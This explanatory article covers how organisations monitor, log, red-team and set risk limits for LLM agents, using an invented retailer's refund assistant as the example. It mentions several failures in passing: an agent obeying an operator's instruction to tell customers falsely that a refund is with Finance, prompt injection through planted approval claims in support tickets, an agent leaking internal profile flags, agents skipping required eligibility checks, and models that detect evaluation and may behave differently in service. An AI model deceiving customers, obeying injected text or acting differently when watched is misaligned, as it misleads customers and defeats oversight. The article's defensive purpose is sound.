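# Operating language models as risk-managed systems: logging, observability, red teaming and risk tolerance in organisations

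## What a deployed language-model system is and why it is watched after release

A language model is a program that reads text and produces more text. Organisations usually connect it to company documents and databases, give it tools that can send emails, change bookings or pay out money, and make it available to customers or staff. A language-model system is the model together with its instructions, data sources, tools, filters and users. When such a system chooses and carries out a series of actions, it is called an agent.

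Any such system will sometimes get things wrong. An organisation that runs one has to decide how often it can accept errors and how serious they can be. These limits are its risk tolerance. To check whether the system stays within them, the organisation needs logs, which are records of what the system did. It also needs observability, which is how well people can use those records to work out what happened and why, including when they have questions nobody foresaw. Finally, it needs red teaming, in which people attack or misuse the system on purpose, with permission, to find how it fails.

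### One refund, step by step

An invented retailer, used here as an example, sells household goods and electronics online. Its refund assistant holds 200,000 conversations a month. It reads order records, searches the retailer's policy documents and can issue refunds of up to €200 without human approval. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe a real system of this kind in *CARE*, at Keeta, a food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan. That system handles refunds and compensation in seven regions and passes some cases to a person.

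The retailer rents its model from a provider, the firm that develops a model or system and puts it on the market. The retailer is the deployer, which means it uses the system in its own work. But it also wrote the instructions and connected the data and tools, so much of what can break is something the retailer set up itself.

Now suppose a customer writes that a €60 pair of headphones arrived with one side dead, and asks for the money back.

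Before that message reaches the model, the retailer's software puts standing instructions in front of it on tone, refund procedure and limits. These instructions can go out of date, contradict each other or simply be wrong. In one test case from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), the operator tells a support agent not to mention a denied refund to customers and to say that the request is with Finance. Nobody has sent anything to Finance, so an agent that obeys gives the customer false information.

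The next step is retrieval, in which software looks up the order, searches the policy documents and adds what it finds to the model's input. It may fetch last year's policy or the record of another customer with a similar name. The material may also be misleading. In another case from the same benchmark, a customer has written in the support ticket that an employee promised a full refund. Putting text in this material to make the model follow an attacker's instructions is called prompt injection.

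The model then produces the next step from all the text it has been given. It may invent a policy clause or miscount the days since delivery. In a long conversation, it may no longer have its early instructions, because many agent frameworks keep only the most recent text (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026, *Agent System Operations*).

When a model requests a refund, its output is a tool call, a request that software run a function. The call can name the wrong order or amount, or come too early. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk with seven tools and a written procedure that requires the agent to confirm that an order is eligible before moving money. Mohammadi designed the refund function to pay even if the agent skips this check, because a real payments interface would do the same.

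A filter checks the draft reply for content such as other people's addresses. It can miss an address, or it can block a harmless reply while the rest of the system continues as though the customer had received it.

Last, the reply itself can promise a credit that no tool can issue, or reveal information that should stay internal. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes a refund agent that wrote in its planning text that it should not reveal the internal flags on a customer's profile. It then listed them in its reply, including "concerns about past refund behavior".

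At Keeta, a meal-delivery company, inspection confirmed faults in 4.60% of cases for GPT-5.4, the OpenAI model in service, and in 1.97% for an in-house model after five rounds of retraining. At the refund assistant's volume, those rates would mean 9,200 and 3,940 faulty conversations a month. These figures indicate only the order of magnitude, because Keeta is in a different business and uses its own definition of a bad case. Jiang and colleagues sort each failure by origin before fixing it, since the fault may lie in the model, the written procedure, a tool or the surrounding software, and retraining the model doesn't fix a broken tool.

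### Why tests before release fall short

The retailer will test the assistant before releasing it to customers, and the tests will catch many problems. But they cover one version of the system on a chosen set of cases, and both the version and the cases become outdated.

Even when nothing else changes, the same input can produce different outputs, because a model normally picks each next word by a weighted random draw. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated office workdays, running each task three times. The best agent, OpenAI's Astra 6.2, solved 84.0% of the tasks at least once and 50.0% every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports a wider gap on 507 business tasks with 20 runs each: the model Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.89% of them and every time on 17.60%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest rate of succeeding every time, at 47.53%.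 These percentages should not be taken as estimates for refunds, which are simpler than many of these tasks, and *CoworkerBench* kept only tasks that at least one of its trial models had failed. What matters to a deployer is the gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time. Two customers with the same broken headphones expect the same answer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the term "outcome consistency" for getting the same result on repeated runs, and gives approvals and denials as the case where users lose trust without it.

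A test can miss such a fault. Suppose the assistant mishandles 2% of conversations about damaged goods, at random. A tester who runs that case 20 times has about a 67% chance (0.98^20) of seeing no failure. If the released assistant then handles 10,000 of these conversations a month, it will mishandle about 200 of them.

Inputs also change. Jiang and colleagues list revised procedures, altered tool formats and hurried prompt fixes among the things that change while an agent is in use, so that behaviour that was correct under one configuration becomes incorrect under the next. Customers' requests change as well. In January the retailer's assistant will deal with people returning gifts someone else bought, a case that may hardly appear in October's transcripts. A change over time in a system's inputs or behaviour is called drift.

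Suppliers also change deployed systems, sometimes for good reasons. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a run of complaints in March and April 2026 to three of the company's own changes to its coding products. One lowered the default amount of reasoning because long waits made the interface look frozen. Another was meant to clear old reasoning from idle sessions once, but a bug cleared it on every turn, which made the model forgetful. The bug had passed human and automated code review and several layers of testing. The third change was an instruction to keep final replies to 100 words unless the task required more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop. Anthropic reverted or fixed all three changes after users complained.

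None of this affected Anthropic's API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model, so a retailer using it would have seen no change. But the retailer could cause a similar problem itself, because adding one sentence about length to the model's instructions can unintentionally make the answers worse.

Finally, attackers learn from what works. A customer who gets a refund by claiming that "your colleague already approved it" can reuse those words next week and post them on a forum, while the retailer's test set contains only the tricks that somebody thought of beforehand. Tests also have a less obvious problem. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) mentions that some models can detect that they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in service.

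### Running, fast and wrong

Conventional monitoring of a web service tracks whether it is up, how quickly it responds and how many requests end in an error. A language-model system can do well on all of these and still give bad answers.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes such a case from August and September 2025. A routing bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. The servers still responded, but their answers were worse. The bug affected 0.8% of requests when it began on 5 August. Its share grew after a routine change to load balancing on 29 August, and reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Two other bugs overlapped with it, one of which could insert Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes,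 and the early complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September, a month after the bug began.

Response time can even improve when quality falls. The cut in default reasoning in March 2026 made the product faster, so a chart of delays would have shown an improvement.

For the refund assistant, the problem is hardest when a faulty process produces the correct outcome. In Mohammadi's simulation, an agent that skips the eligibility check on a full-price item can still refund the correct amount and send the same reply as a careful agent, but it will also refund the next customer whose order is ineligible. A judge model (a language model that grades another's output) that read only the request and the reply flagged these faulty runs no more often than the matching correct runs, because the text was identical in both. The difference appears only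 in a trace, the record of every step.

### Risk, control and incident

A risk is a possible harmful event, measured by how likely it is and how much damage it would do. If the assistant wrongly pays out €40 in one conversation in 1,000, it makes 200 wrong payments a month, totalling €8,000. Bank supervisors use a narrower definition. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models, which may follow from decisions based on their output. Under the same guidance, even a sound and accurate model carries high risk if people misapply it. The financial definition is too narrow for a retailer, because a leaked address or an unfair refusal does harm that may never show up as a loss.

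A control is any measure that makes the event less likely or less damaging, such as the €200 refund limit. A persistent customer may talk the model past the limit if it exists only as a sentence in the instructions, but cannot do so if the refund function itself rejects larger amounts. Even then, the limit applies to each payment and not to the number of payments, so 500 fraudulent refunds at the maximum would cost €100,000.

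An incident is an event that caused harm, or a control failure that could have. Rao and colleagues found that the term "AI incident" still lacks a clear definition, so the retailer has to write down for itself whether one mistaken €15 refund counts, or only a pattern of them.

### What there is to monitor

Rao and colleagues wrote the report NIST AI 800-4 for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which published it in March 2026. They began with 23 papers and a draft list of categories, and also asked three language models to suggest categories. In April and May 2025 they held three workshops: one with 33 participants from federal agencies, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 people from companies, universities and testing organisations. (These add up to 216, but the report gives a total of over 250.) The reading list grew to 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted statements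 from the workshops and the literature by theme, which produced six categories of monitoring.

| Category | Question in NIST AI 800-4 | What the retailer might measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of refunds that match the policy in force that day |
| Operational | Is service consistent across the infrastructure? | Response time, failed order look-ups |
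| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | Whether customers understand a refusal and can reach a person |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Planted claims of staff approval, many refunds to one account |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to regulations and directives? | Whether refusals respect consumer law and the provider's terms |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether people writing in a second language meet more refusals |

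The last row fits a single shop poorly, since the category concerns wide downstream effects. The boundaries between the other categories are also loose, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a skipped eligibility check is a functionality fault, probably a compliance fault, and also a security matter if a customer provoked it.

The exercise gathered what practitioners say and write, but did not measure which kinds of monitoring catch faults. Its workshop quotations come from notes, not recordings. The papers focused more on security, while workshop participants talked more about human factors. Operational monitoring received relatively little comment in either, perhaps because ordinary software teams already know how to do it.

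### Where the practice comes from

Knowledge of how to run and monitor software after release is decades old. In site reliability engineering, engineers set numerical targets for a service and check whether it meets them. According to Rao and colleagues, software developers were converging by 2008 on DevOps, which combines writing software with running it and automates the tests in between. MLOps applied these practices to systems that learn from data and added checks for drift. The newest terms are LLMOps, for language-model applications, and AgentOps, for agents. Wang and colleagues argue that AgentOps deserves a separate label because conventional software behaves largely as its program logic specifies, whereas an agent can fail through bad reasoning or misuse of a tool even when the infrastructure is working properly.

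Banks developed similar habits through lending, where they had long relied on statistical models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, had guidance on examining credit-scoring models in 1997, according to the OCC bulletin that rescinds it. The Federal Reserve issued its letter SR 11-7 in April 2011 and replaced it on 17 April 2026 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Under the new guidance, banks should validate models, generally before first use, and monitor them afterwards. The same principles apply to models from outside vendors, even where the vendor keeps the code secret. Models should also face "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough standing to get something changed.

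Nearly all of this would suit the refund assistant, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are novel and rapidly evolving. The OCC (2026) covered these systems some months later in a framework for bank examiners, which uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following an executive order. Its main principle is that controls could tighten as the consequences of failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. The retailer is not a bank and does not have to follow any of this, but by that principle its refund assistant needs closer control than a far more capable model that writes its product descriptions.

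## How risk tolerance is set

Once the retailer knows that the refund assistant needs close control, somebody still has to choose how many wrong refunds to tolerate and decide what happens when the assistant exceeds that number.

### Appetite, tolerance, capacity and limit

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines risk appetite in its risk vocabulary, Guide 73 (2009), as the amount and type of risk that an organisation is willing to take on or keep. It defines risk tolerance as the readiness of an organisation or stakeholder to bear the risk that remains after treatment (once controls are in place) to achieve its objectives. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, adapts the ISO definition of tolerance but leaves out the words about treatment.

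In practice, appetite is a broad statement from the board. The retailer's board might state that it accepts some loss to error and fraud in return for fast refunds, but not the exposure of customers' data. Tolerance sets limits for one particular risk, for example that wrong refunds may cost up to €10,000 a month.

Risk capacity, a term from finance, is the most an organisation could lose and still pay its bills and meet its other obligations. For this retailer it might be €2 million. Capacity should be far above tolerance, since a company that tolerates every loss it can survive could be forced to close by one bad month. Organisations can easily overestimate their capacity by counting on insurance. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025 (presumably from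 a small base), while standard policies leave significant gaps in cover.

An operating limit is a threshold that staff or software apply in daily work, such as the €200 maximum for one refund. The retailer sets its operating limits so that somebody can react before losses reach the tolerance.

NIST's framework is voluntary and divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation that follows it sets and documents its risk tolerance, then directs its effort to the largest risks. NIST prescribes no level of tolerance, because what is acceptable depends on the use and changes with law, policy and social norms. Two retailers could both follow the framework, one with a limit of €1,000 a month and the other with €100,000. The one exception is where severe harm is happening or imminent, when NIST says the organisation should safely stop development and deployment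 until it can manage the risk. NIST also acknowledges that in some settings nobody may yet know how to specify a risk tolerance for AI.

### Harms, tiers and an owner

The retailer starts by listing what could go wrong, and for whom. The assistant could give refunds to people who aren't entitled to them, or refuse people who are. It could disclose somebody's address. Because the shop sells electronics, the assistant could also tell a customer to keep charging a tablet with a swollen battery.

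Reducing some of these harms can increase others. A wrongful refusal of €40 saves the retailer €40, at least until the customer complains or shops elsewhere. If the retailer limited only wrong payments, the easiest way to meet that limit would be to have the assistant refuse every unclear case, so wrongful refusals need their own limit.

A company with dozens of uses for language models can't examine them all closely, so it sorts them into tiers. It can use the method in the Federal Reserve's guidance, under which banks judge a model's "materiality" by its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much of the business its output affects. Exposure can be expressed as a number. The refund assistant handles 200,000 conversations a month and can refund up to €200 in each, so its permissions would let it pay out €40 million a month if nothing else stopped it, though nobody expects that to happen.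 The model that writes product descriptions can't pay out any money.

Singapore's financial regulator proposed a slightly different test in November 2025. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management*, under the draft firms should consider at least impact, complexity and reliance. They would assess these twice, before controls (inherent risk) and after them (residual risk). The €40 million is close to an inherent-risk figure for the assistant, and the residual-risk figure depends on the caps worked out below.

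ASIFMA (2026), a trade association of about 150 financial firms in Asia, urged the regulator not to make complexity a primary driver of risk categories, arguing that risk comes from how a firm uses AI, how much the firm relies on it and what the impact could be. ASIFMA's members have an interest in the answer, because they would bear the cost of stricter tiers. But the refund assistant supports their argument, because a crude program with the same permissions could lose just as much money. Complexity still matters, because the harder a system is to understand, the less the retailer should trust its own estimate of how often the system fails. The Federal Reserve uses complexity in roughly this way, counting it towards a model's inherent risk but not towards its materiality.

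The retailer sorts its uses of language models into three tiers. The description writer goes in the lowest, with an inventory entry and some basic rules. A tool that drafts replies for staff to check goes in the middle. The refund assistant goes in the top tier, where every use gets numerical limits, a plan for switching it off and a named owner.

The owner is one person who is accountable for the limits and has the authority to stop refunds. The head of customer service is a reasonable choice, and a better one than the engineer who built the assistant, since engineers usually get credit for keeping systems running. The retailer can't pass the job to the firm that supplies the model. Singapore now applies that principle to finance. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions are accountable for the AI in the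 services they deliver, even when someone else develops or operates it.

### A budget of 250 mistakes

Suppose the board accepts losses of up to €10,000 a month from wrong refunds, and a review of past mistakes puts the average wrong refund at €40. Then:

€10,000 ÷ €40 = 250 wrong refunds a month

250 ÷ 200,000 = 0.125% of conversations

That is one conversation in 800, so the earlier example of one wrong payment in 1,000 would be within the limit.

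Site reliability engineers call an allowance like this an error budget. A web service with a target of 99.9% availability can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. The team can use those minutes for risky upgrades or lose them to faults, but once they are gone it stops making changes and works on stability. The same approach suits refunds, where the organisation can accept some mistakes as a normal part of running the assistant, up to a fixed limit.

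A budget of 250 wrong refunds a month averages about eight a day. If a faulty policy update raises the figure to 80 a day, that is still only 1.2% of conversations, but it uses up the month's budget in about three days (250 ÷ 80 = 3.1). A manager who looks only at the monthly total would find 2,400 wrong refunds on day 30, at a cost of €96,000.

The retailer therefore watches how fast the budget is shrinking as well as how much is left, and agrees its responses in advance:

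| Wrong refunds | How long the budget lasts | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 8 a day | The whole month | None |
| 25 a day | 10 days | The owner looks for a cause |
| 80 a day | 3 days | No other changes to the system; staff approve refunds above €50 |
| 250 in the month | Spent | The assistant loses the refund tool until the owner has found and fixed the cause |

This only works if somebody counts the wrong refunds, and measuring a rate as low as 0.125% takes a large sample.

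Agreeing the responses in advance matters because, when a response is needed, there will be good reasons to wait, such as a queue of customers or a fix that is nearly ready. Similarly, according to Baker McKenzie's summary, the Singapore regulatory draft included contingency plans for high-risk uses and controls for retiring AI that exceeds the firm's risk tolerance.

Taking away the refund tool also moves work to staff. If one conversation in ten ends in a refund, they must handle about 670 refunds a day. A retailer that cut its service team when the assistant arrived may be unable to follow its own rule. It should check this before the first breach, and either keep enough trained staff or accept that refunds will take several days while the tool is off.

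The retailer could start by counting a customer's €40 loss the same as its own, which gives a second limit of 250 wrongful refusals a month. The number is debatable, but having a second limit removes the incentive to meet one by breaking the other.

### Why an average does not bound an attack

The budget is based on mistakes of ordinary size and frequency, but a thief can choose both. Someone who finds wording that reliably produces a refund could automate it and collect 500 refunds of €200 in one day. That would cost €100,000, ten times the monthly limit. But 500 errors is only twice the number budgeted and 0.25% of the month's conversations, so a chart of the error rate would show a fairly modest rise.

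The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, has also warned that autonomous AI brings risks that can "materialise at great speed", as reported in The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

A better estimate of the average wouldn't help here. The retailer needs a ceiling on what the assistant can pay out in a given time, together with a limit on how long a theft can go unnoticed:

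largest loss = daily cap × days until the retailer stops the theft

With a cap of €2,000 a day, and detection and a stop within two days, the largest loss is €4,000.

The cap can't apply to every refund. If a tenth of conversations end in a refund averaging €40, honest refunds alone come to nearly €27,000 a day. So the retailer applies the cap only to refunds that the assistant pays before the goods come back, which are the easiest to steal. All other refunds wait until the warehouse has scanned the parcel. A cap of €2,000 leaves room for 50 typical early refunds a day, and requests beyond that go to a person. The formula covers only losses from early refunds. Return fraud, such as sending back a box of stones instead of the goods, needs a different control.

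The way the cap resets matters too. If it resets at midnight and a theft runs from Monday noon to Wednesday noon, the thief can use three daily allowances and take €6,000 in 48 hours. A cap on any rolling 24-hour period prevents this. Slow detection costs more, because the same cap lets €60,000 through if nobody notices for 30 days. A month is a plausible assumption, given that Anthropic took that long to fix its routing bug in 2025.

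A cap also lets an attacker easily delay honest customers. Ten requests of €200 use up a day's allowance, after which those customers have to wait for a member of staff. The retailer would much rather accept these delays than lose €100,000.

The €4,000 comes on top of ordinary mistakes. If those cost €8,000 in a month, one attack takes the total to €12,000, above the limit. The retailer could cut the budget for ordinary mistakes to €6,000, or 150 wrong refunds, to leave room for an attack. Here it keeps that budget at 250 wrong refunds and sets a separate limit of €4,000 for each attack. The board should know that it has agreed to a possible loss of €14,000 in a month with one attack, and more with two.

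### What US banks must still do

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve issued guidance, letter SR 26-2, jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but it can be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on models.

The new guidance is looser than the 2011 version. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that it drops the expectations that banks review each model at least once a year and that a bank's board or its delegates review model policies annually. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may only need to identify the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act on violations of law or on unsafe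 practices that result from poor management of model risk.

Like NIST, the agencies supply no numbers. Banks set their own performance thresholds, and may have grounds to adjust or rebuild a model if its results persistently fall outside them. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete, the Federal Reserve suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. The retailer could do something similar by capping the assistant's refunds at €50 in its first month.

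The guidance also covers aggregate risk, including the case where several models depend on the same data or methods. If the retailer adds an assistant for exchanges and another for vouchers, each with its own limit of €10,000, it has accepted total losses of up to €30,000 across the two new assistants and the existing one. If all three run on the same rented model, one bad update could use up all three limits in the same week.

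The same footnote that excludes generative and agentic AI says that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for these tools. Sullivan & Cromwell conclude that these systems remain subject to the general expectations for bank risk management. A bank with a refund agent still has to obey consumer and privacy law, assess how much damage the agent could do, put controls in place and be ready to defend them to an examiner.

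American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that banks' existing duties still apply, but the other American Banker article criticises the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI themselves. Both seem right, because banks have the duty but SR 26-2 gives them no standard for judging whether they have met it for agents.

The agencies promised to start filling the gap by formally requesting public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said they would issue this request for information "in the near future". Almost three months later, on 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. It is unclear whether the agencies have issued it since. The OCC's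 later framework for its examiners covers generative and agentic systems, but it isn't a substitute for joint guidance from all three agencies.

### Singapore includes agents from the start

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and cover all forms of AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* specifies that this includes generative AI and AI agents.

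The main expectations in Singapore's guidelines are that financial institutions oversee AI risks with clear accountability, manage them from development to retirement, control the risks of third-party AI, and do all this in proportion to the risk (Xinhua, 2026, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*). As part of this oversight, the board and senior management should set a clear risk appetite (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). The parts on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and staff capability take effect a year later.

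The division of work between boards and managers was also disputed during the consultation. ASIFMA found the board's proposed duties too detailed and wanted boards to set the strategy and risk appetite, then delegate daily oversight. That seems sensible for the retailer too. Its board can judge whether €10,000 a month is a fair price for fast refunds, but it has no special insight into whether the early-refund cap should be €2,000 or €2,500.

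ASIFMA also asked whether several agents running on one underlying system would each need an entry in a firm's inventory. The answer affects the limits, because the inventory may omit individual agents' permissions, such as permission to spend money, if it lists only the shared system, or their common point of failure if it lists only the agents.

Banks have more guidance in Singapore, where they know that their appetite statements have to cover agents, but the detail is still to come. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance for agents would be useful. Some of it may draw on a white paper that MAS published with financial and technology firms in July 2026. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes it as a proposed framework for governing agents as they carry out financial tasks. An earlier industry handbook, summarised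 in Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*, ties the amount of governance to the firm's business, its scale of AI use and its risk appetite. A firm with a large appetite could therefore justify lighter governance, which is a good reason for someone outside the project to question the appetite first.

### Are the numbers worth having?

The 0.125% limit is less precise than it looks, because the €40 average comes only from the mistakes that staff happened to find. If the true average is €25, the retailer can afford 400 wrong refunds a month, and if it is €80, only 125. The €10,000 monthly figure is also a judgement that a different board would have made differently.

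The retailer can defend its €10,000 limit by comparing it with the cost of checking refunds. At one refund in every ten conversations, the assistant issues 20,000 refunds a month. If a person could check each of them for €1, checking them all would cost €20,000. Losses well above that would justify the checks, but losses of €10,000 don't, on financial grounds alone. The arithmetic is rough, but it shows that a limit of €100,000 would be too high. The limit in euros takes precedence, so staff should recalculate the 250 whenever the average changes. A policy that only promised to keep errors "low" would be worse, because people could argue about whether 80 wrong refunds a day was low while the losses continued.

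Rare, severe harms are harder to deal with because they have no usable rate. Suppose the assistant gives a customer's new address to a violent former partner. The retailer may never have seen this happen. If an event has not occurred in *n* independent conversations, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n*, because (1 − 3/*n*)^*n* is about 5%. A year of 2.4 million conversations without a case is therefore still compatible with about three cases the following year. This assumes that the system stays the same and that someone would have noticed any earlier case.

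Organisations usually prohibit harms like this outright instead of setting an acceptable rate. As with the €200 refund limit, instructions alone can't enforce the prohibition, so the retailer removes the permission that makes the harm possible. The assistant can confirm that a parcel is going to "the address on file" but can't read that address, so it can't disclose it, whatever a caller says.

Managers already limit what their staff can do, and those limits are a useful minimum for an AI agent. Tan (2026), in *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*, quotes Menon, the former head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), asking why anyone would give an AI agent looser boundaries than an experienced portfolio manager. A shop, for example, wouldn't let a new employee pay out unlimited refunds or browse customers' addresses. Its AI assistant probably needs tighter limits than the employee, since it handles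 thousands of conversations a day and a trick that works once may work in all of them.

Restricting an assistant's permissions makes it less useful and doesn't remove every risk. An assistant that can't read addresses can't help a customer who mistyped one. No permission setting stops a model from giving bad advice about a swollen battery, because the advice itself can cause harm. The retailer can send any message that mentions heat, smoke or swelling straight to a person, but some customers will describe the problem in other words. This leaves a small risk of serious injury that nobody can quantify. The retailer has to decide whether to use the assistant for those products at all, and could reasonably exclude anything with a large battery.

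The objection I find hardest to answer is that the people who bear the harm did not set the limit.

The retailer can risk its own €10,000 as it likes, but a customer who wrongly loses a refund or has their address leaked never agreed to the retailer's risk budget.

ISO's definition allows for this point, since it covers a stakeholder's readiness to bear risk as well as the organisation's. In the EU, a buyer of faulty goods has a legal right to a remedy, and a budget of 250 wrongful refusals doesn't suspend that right for the 250 people refused. The retailer can use the budget only to decide when to intervene in the system. Each customer still needs a quick way to reach a person who can reverse the decision.

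A total can also hide differences between groups. Suppose a tenth of conversations are with people writing in a second language, and these people receive half of the 250 wrongful refusals. Their rate is 125 in 20,000, or 0.625%, against 0.07% for everyone else. The retailer is exactly on its limit, but these customers are nine times as likely to be wrongly refused. A separate limit for each group would show the difference, provided that the retailer can identify the groups lawfully and has enough cases to compare. The retailer could also ask customers and consumer organisations what they consider acceptable before the board votes, although the board would still make the decision.

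## What to log

The retailer can count its wrong refunds, or find out why one happened, only if it kept the right records at the time. So it has to decide in advance which facts staff will need about each conversation, including for disputes that nobody has thought of yet.

### Four kinds of record

People often use "log" to mean any record of what a system did. Engineers also use the word more narrowly, for a timestamped entry about a single event, such as "14:03:22 payment service did not respond".

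A metric is a number that software measures repeatedly, such as refunds per hour. Metrics show how much or how often something happens, and they cost little to store for years. But they combine all customers in one figure, so nobody can trace a metric back to the customer who is complaining.

A trace records one task from start to end, showing how its result came about. It consists of spans, one for each step. Each span records the step's start and end times, a set of named fields, and which other span it belongs under. All the spans of a task share an identifier, so software can reassemble them in order.

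An audit record shows who took an action and who allowed it. For a refund, it would include the customer's account, the service that paid, the amount, and the rule or person that permitted it. A trace may contain the same facts, but engineers can discard most traces and still learn a lot from the rest. An auditor, and in some cases the law, requires an audit record for every refund, in a form that nobody can edit without detection.

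### A disputed refund, span by span

The customer with the €60 headphones from the earlier example writes on 14 January, three days after delivery. The assistant refunds her at once, but only €45, and explains that the retailer keeps 25% of the price of opened audio products. She complains because the headphones were already broken when she opened the box.

The trace of her request has ten spans. The first covers the whole task, and the other nine sit under it.

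| Span | Seconds | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task | 0.0–9.4 | Customer account and login method; conversation identifier; refund assistant, version 3.4; instructions, version 41; refund paid, reply sent |
| Order look-up | 0.1–0.3 | Argument: order 58213. Result: headphones, €60, delivered 11 January |
| Policy search | 0.3–0.8 | Query: "headphones faulty refund". Found: returns policy, 2025 edition |
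| Model call | 0.8–2.9 | Requested and responding model; output: a request to check eligibility |
| Eligibility check | 2.9–3.1 | Arguments: order 58213, "faulty". Result: eligible |
| Model call | 3.1–5.6 | Requested and responding model; output: a request to refund €45 |
| Refund | 5.6–6.3 | Arguments: order 58213, €45. Approval: none needed below €200. Early-refund cap: €1,240 of €2,000 already used. Result: paid, with a payment reference |
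| Model call | 6.3–8.8 | Requested and responding model; output: draft reply mentioning the 25% fee |
| Filter | 8.8–9.0 | Filter version 12; no address or card number found; reply allowed |
| Delivery | 9.0–9.4 | Reply reached the customer's chat window |

A member of staff can settle the dispute by working backwards. The refund call was for €45, so the model requested that amount and the payment service deducted nothing. The model's input included the 2025 returns policy, which applied the fee to all opened audio products. The 2026 policy applies it only when customers have changed their minds. Somebody had published the new policy without removing the old one from the search index, and the retailer owes the customer €15.

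Staff can also use these records to find other affected customers, although nobody designed the trace with that in mind. They can look for every refund since 1 January that followed a search returning the 2025 policy, and repay those customers before they write in.

The trace doesn't show whether the refund was right, because its last span closes after 9.4 seconds and the complaint arrives days later. The complaint and the warehouse scan that confirms the headphones came back must both include the conversation identifier so that they can be linked to the trace.

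### What goes missing with each field

Every field costs some effort to record, so it helps to imagine this dispute with one of them absent.

| Without this field | Staff can't tell |
|---|---|
| Customer account and login method | Whether the account holder made the request, or how many requests one person made |
| Assistant name and version | Which of the retailer's assistants acted, and whether a new release brought in the fault |
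| Version of the instructions | Whether somebody's edit to the instructions led to the deduction |
| Responding model | Whether the provider had switched models |
| Documents found, with their edition | Whether the model misread the current policy or correctly followed an old one |
| Tool arguments | Whether the model requested €45 or the payment service took off €15 |
| Tool results | Whether any money moved |
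| Filter decision | Whether the filter checked the reply, and what it found |
| Approval | Whether a rule or a person let the payment through |
| Shared identifier | Which spans belong to this customer's request |

The policy's edition is easy to leave out of the log, but without it staff would probably fix the wrong problem. They would see the assistant charging a fee for faulty goods, find no such fee in the current policy, conclude that the model had invented it, and add a sentence to the instructions. The old policy would stay in the index, along with its outdated return address and deadlines.

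A version number for the instructions is enough only if the retailer keeps every past version and people remember to update the number. They tend to forget when they are rushing out a fix. A hash, which is a short code that software computes from the text, is safer because it changes whenever the text does.

The assistant also needs its own identity. If it signs in to the payment service with an account that staff also use, nobody can later tell its refunds from theirs. When a refund needs no approval, the approval field should contain "none needed", because a blank could mean that approval wasn't required, that nobody gave it, or that the software failed to record it.

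### Shared names for the fields

The retailer could invent its own names for all of this. But Groves (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* that a supplier's private names tie a company to that supplier, because switching means rewriting the recording code.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that offers a common way to create and transmit such records. It also publishes "semantic conventions", agreed names for the things the records describe. These let different people write recording code for different libraries and programming languages and still produce compatible records (OpenTelemetry, 2026).

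OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* ranks the fields by how necessary they are. It requires only two for every model call, the operation (such as "chat") and the provider. It requires others conditionally, including the type of error if the call failed, and the requested model and conversation identifier if the software has them. Recommended fields include the responding model, the reason the model stopped, and the number of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write, and that providers usually bill for). The fields for the instructions, the messages and the list of available tools are opt-in, so they stay empty unless the user turns them on.

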